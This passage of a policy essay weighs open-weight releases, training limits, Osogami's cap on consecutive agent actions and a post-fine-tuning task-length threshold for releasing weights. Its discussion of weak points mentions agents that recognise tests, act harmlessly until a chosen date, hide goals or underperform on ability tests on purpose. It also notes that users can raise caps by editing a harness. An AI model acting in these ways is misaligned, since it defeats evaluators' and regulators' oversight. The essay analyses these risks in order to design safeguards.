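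Tiers also need standards that apply to every developer. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that, by their account, scored higher than Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure weapons risk, so the two companies may not have been judging the same danger, and there was no common test to show whether they disagreed. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop shared thresholds. Their examples are mostly about misuse, so a tier for agents that work on long tasks would need a separate test.

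### Publishing the weights

Once a model's weights are published, a limit on training objectives binds only the original developer. A licence could forbid others to train the model as an agent, but licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes despite terms that prohibited this. Authorities could act against a company that openly sold a forbidden agent, but a company that used one privately would be much harder to find.

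Publishing the weights would also weaken Amodei's proposal that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. If the lab published the weights during that time, outsiders could immediately use the model for AI research, so the waiting period would need a matching delay on publication.

Özcan and colleagues also describe Deep-Lock, an early-stage technique that might encrypt a model's parameters so that only people with a key could modify it. If this worked against determined attackers, a developer could let anyone run the weights while controlling who could train them. Nobody has shown that it does, and even if it did, users could still build agents by running the locked model in a harness.

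A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control of the model but lets anyone study and adapt it. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, and that GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. A release rule need not affect most of these models and projects, because models vary widely in size. Even among the ten most downloaded text models, the largest had about 400 times as many parameters as the smallest.

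### The case for open weights

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the letter followed the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the best American ones. In the letter, published by Microsoft (2026), the companies argue that open models spread access to AI, encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they depend on. They also count the freedom to modify a model as a benefit, and a limit on retraining would remove part of that freedom.

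The US government had reached a more cautious conclusion two years earlier. In July 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently. It warned that a ban would also prevent researchers and regulators from gathering the evidence they needed.

Work on third-party training supports the NTIA's warning. The Nebius team could test how much agent training adds to Qwen2.5 because Alibaba had published the weights, and Alparslan and colleagues could follow changes in Olmo 3 because its developers had published checkpoints. Most such experiments used models of 72 billion parameters or fewer, so they would still be possible if only much stronger models were restricted. But some questions can't be studied on small models. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained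 open models on insecure code, only two very large ones became misaligned consistently.

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, argues that volunteers who maintain open-source software often can't get into restricted programmes for the best security models, so they miss bugs they could have fixed. He says well-funded attackers can get access to such models or train open ones by reinforcement learning. If so, restricting access could weaken defenders before it weakens attackers. Sanfilippo still thinks models are close to being dangerous enough to need strong common rules inside the labs, overseen by an international body that governments recognise.

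In *An open letter to Dario*, Jake Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, calls for a law that would require companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He argues that this would slow the AI race, presumably because a company would earn less from a model that its competitors could also run. The law would exempt internal models, so a company could keep its strongest agents for its own use. But training limits are weakest when weights are published, and the law would put every public model in that position. It therefore conflicts with training limits unless the slowdown is large enough to make up for everything that third parties could add through further training.

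Anthropic didn't sign the industry letter, but it doesn't want a ban either. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models wouldn't stop bad actors, because few bad actors are legitimate American businesses (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*). The Decoder also reports that in June Anthropic proposed security requirements for weights and an agency with the authority to block risky models.

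Amodei's exception for models without dangerous capabilities leaves open the main disagreement, which is whether to judge a model as published or by what a third party could readily make from it. A strong base model without agent training could qualify under the first reading but might not under the second, so companies that agree on the principle could still disagree about almost every frontier release.

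### Limiting autonomy instead of training

Other researchers would restrict what an agent does, regardless of how it was trained. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring and controlling agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence. Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research would limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement.

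In the simplest version of Osogami's rule, agents may take T consecutive actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low existential risk. A developer would tell the regulator which actions its agent can take, what the cap is and how the agent has behaved on shorter runs. An agent that reached the cap would either stop or continue under close human supervision. The cap could apply only to actions that affect the outside world, not to internal reasoning.

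When several agents work together, Osogami would count all their actions as one connected structure. In a product like Kimi K2.5, with 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls, each sub-agent makes 15 calls on average. A cap of 100 calls per agent would therefore have no effect, but a cap of 100 for the whole job would stop it early.

Osogami's rule covers agents that a limit on outcome reward would miss, such as those trained by imitation or built from a base model with a good harness. It also covers agents that become more capable by thinking for longer at run time. It doesn't require a regulator to decide which training methods are dangerous.

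The evidence from shorter runs is the weak point. Osogami warns that an agent might recognise a test, or behave harmlessly until a chosen date. It could pass tests at every length up to T − 1 and still cause harm later. Regulators could also raise the cap from 100 actions to 10,000 in small steps, none of which looked risky by itself.

Enforcing a cap on an agent's autonomy depends on who runs the model. A hosting company can count the agent's actions and stop it at the limit. Osogami suggests that agents could also count their own actions and shut themselves down, but accepts that malicious users would find ways around this. Someone who has downloaded the weights may only need to change a number in the harness to raise the cap, which is much easier than retraining the model. A cap on autonomy therefore depends on control of the weights at least as much as a training limit does.

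### A release threshold on agency after fine-tuning

A regulator could connect the two kinds of limit by asking how capable an agent others could make from a model. Let A(B) be the longest task the model can complete, at a chosen success rate, after the best available agent training that costs B. The developer could publish the weights only if

A(B) < L,

where L is the longest task that the regulator considers safe for an agent nobody controls.

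Suppose L is 8 hours and B is $3 million. A model that completes 30-minute tasks as it stands and 2-hour tasks after training could be released with open weights. A model that completes 10-hour tasks after training could not, even if it also started at 30 minutes, but the developer could still offer it through a hosted service. The developer or the evaluators Amodei proposes would measure task length after training with a worst-case fine-tuning test. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes running such tests during pretraining by fine-tuning partly trained checkpoints. Early tests would also help address Barnett's concern that some models are too dangerous to create, because they could give a warning before the model was finished.

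A fixed threshold L has one clear advantage over comparing each model with those already available. OpenAI's gpt-oss team warned about a gradual series of releases, and L would stop such a series at the same point however small the steps were. But it couldn't undo earlier releases. If training can bring an open model people have already downloaded to 10 hours, blocking another model with the same result achieves little.

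Training methods also improve after the test. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies those rates to agent training and leaves out changes in chip prices.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost two years later of training that costs $3 million now | Test budget needed to match a $3 million project two years later |
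|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $333,000 | $27 million |
| 60-fold | $833 | $10.8 billion |

A large developer could afford the lower test budget but not the higher one. Even with an unlimited budget, it couldn't test with methods that nobody has invented yet. A regulator could allow for this by permitting the release of only those models that reach no more than, say, a quarter of L in the test. But nobody knows how large that margin should be or what the right value of L is. Barnett similarly argues that AI governance in general has no reliable sign that a point of no return is near.

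A threshold on task length also measures only ability, not any goals a model acquires during retraining. Højmark and colleagues' test of reward-seeking could add some evidence about goals, but Cohen's objection to testing applies most strongly to tests of this kind, because a capable agent with a hidden goal has a reason to keep it hidden. Such an agent might also deliberately do badly on a test of ability, although training that rewards success would work against this.

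These problems make a low score less informative than a high one. If a test produces an agent that exceeds L, the regulator has direct evidence that a third party with the same budget could build one. If the agent falls short, the regulator knows only that one team failed with the methods of the time. A regulator could therefore treat a high score as sufficient reason to withhold the weights, and a low score as permission to move to the next, more open setting. For example, the model might spend six months on a hosted service and another year with vetted researchers, with a new test before each step. This would delay outside researchers and competitors, but the developer could still publish the weights later, whereas it could not recall them once published.
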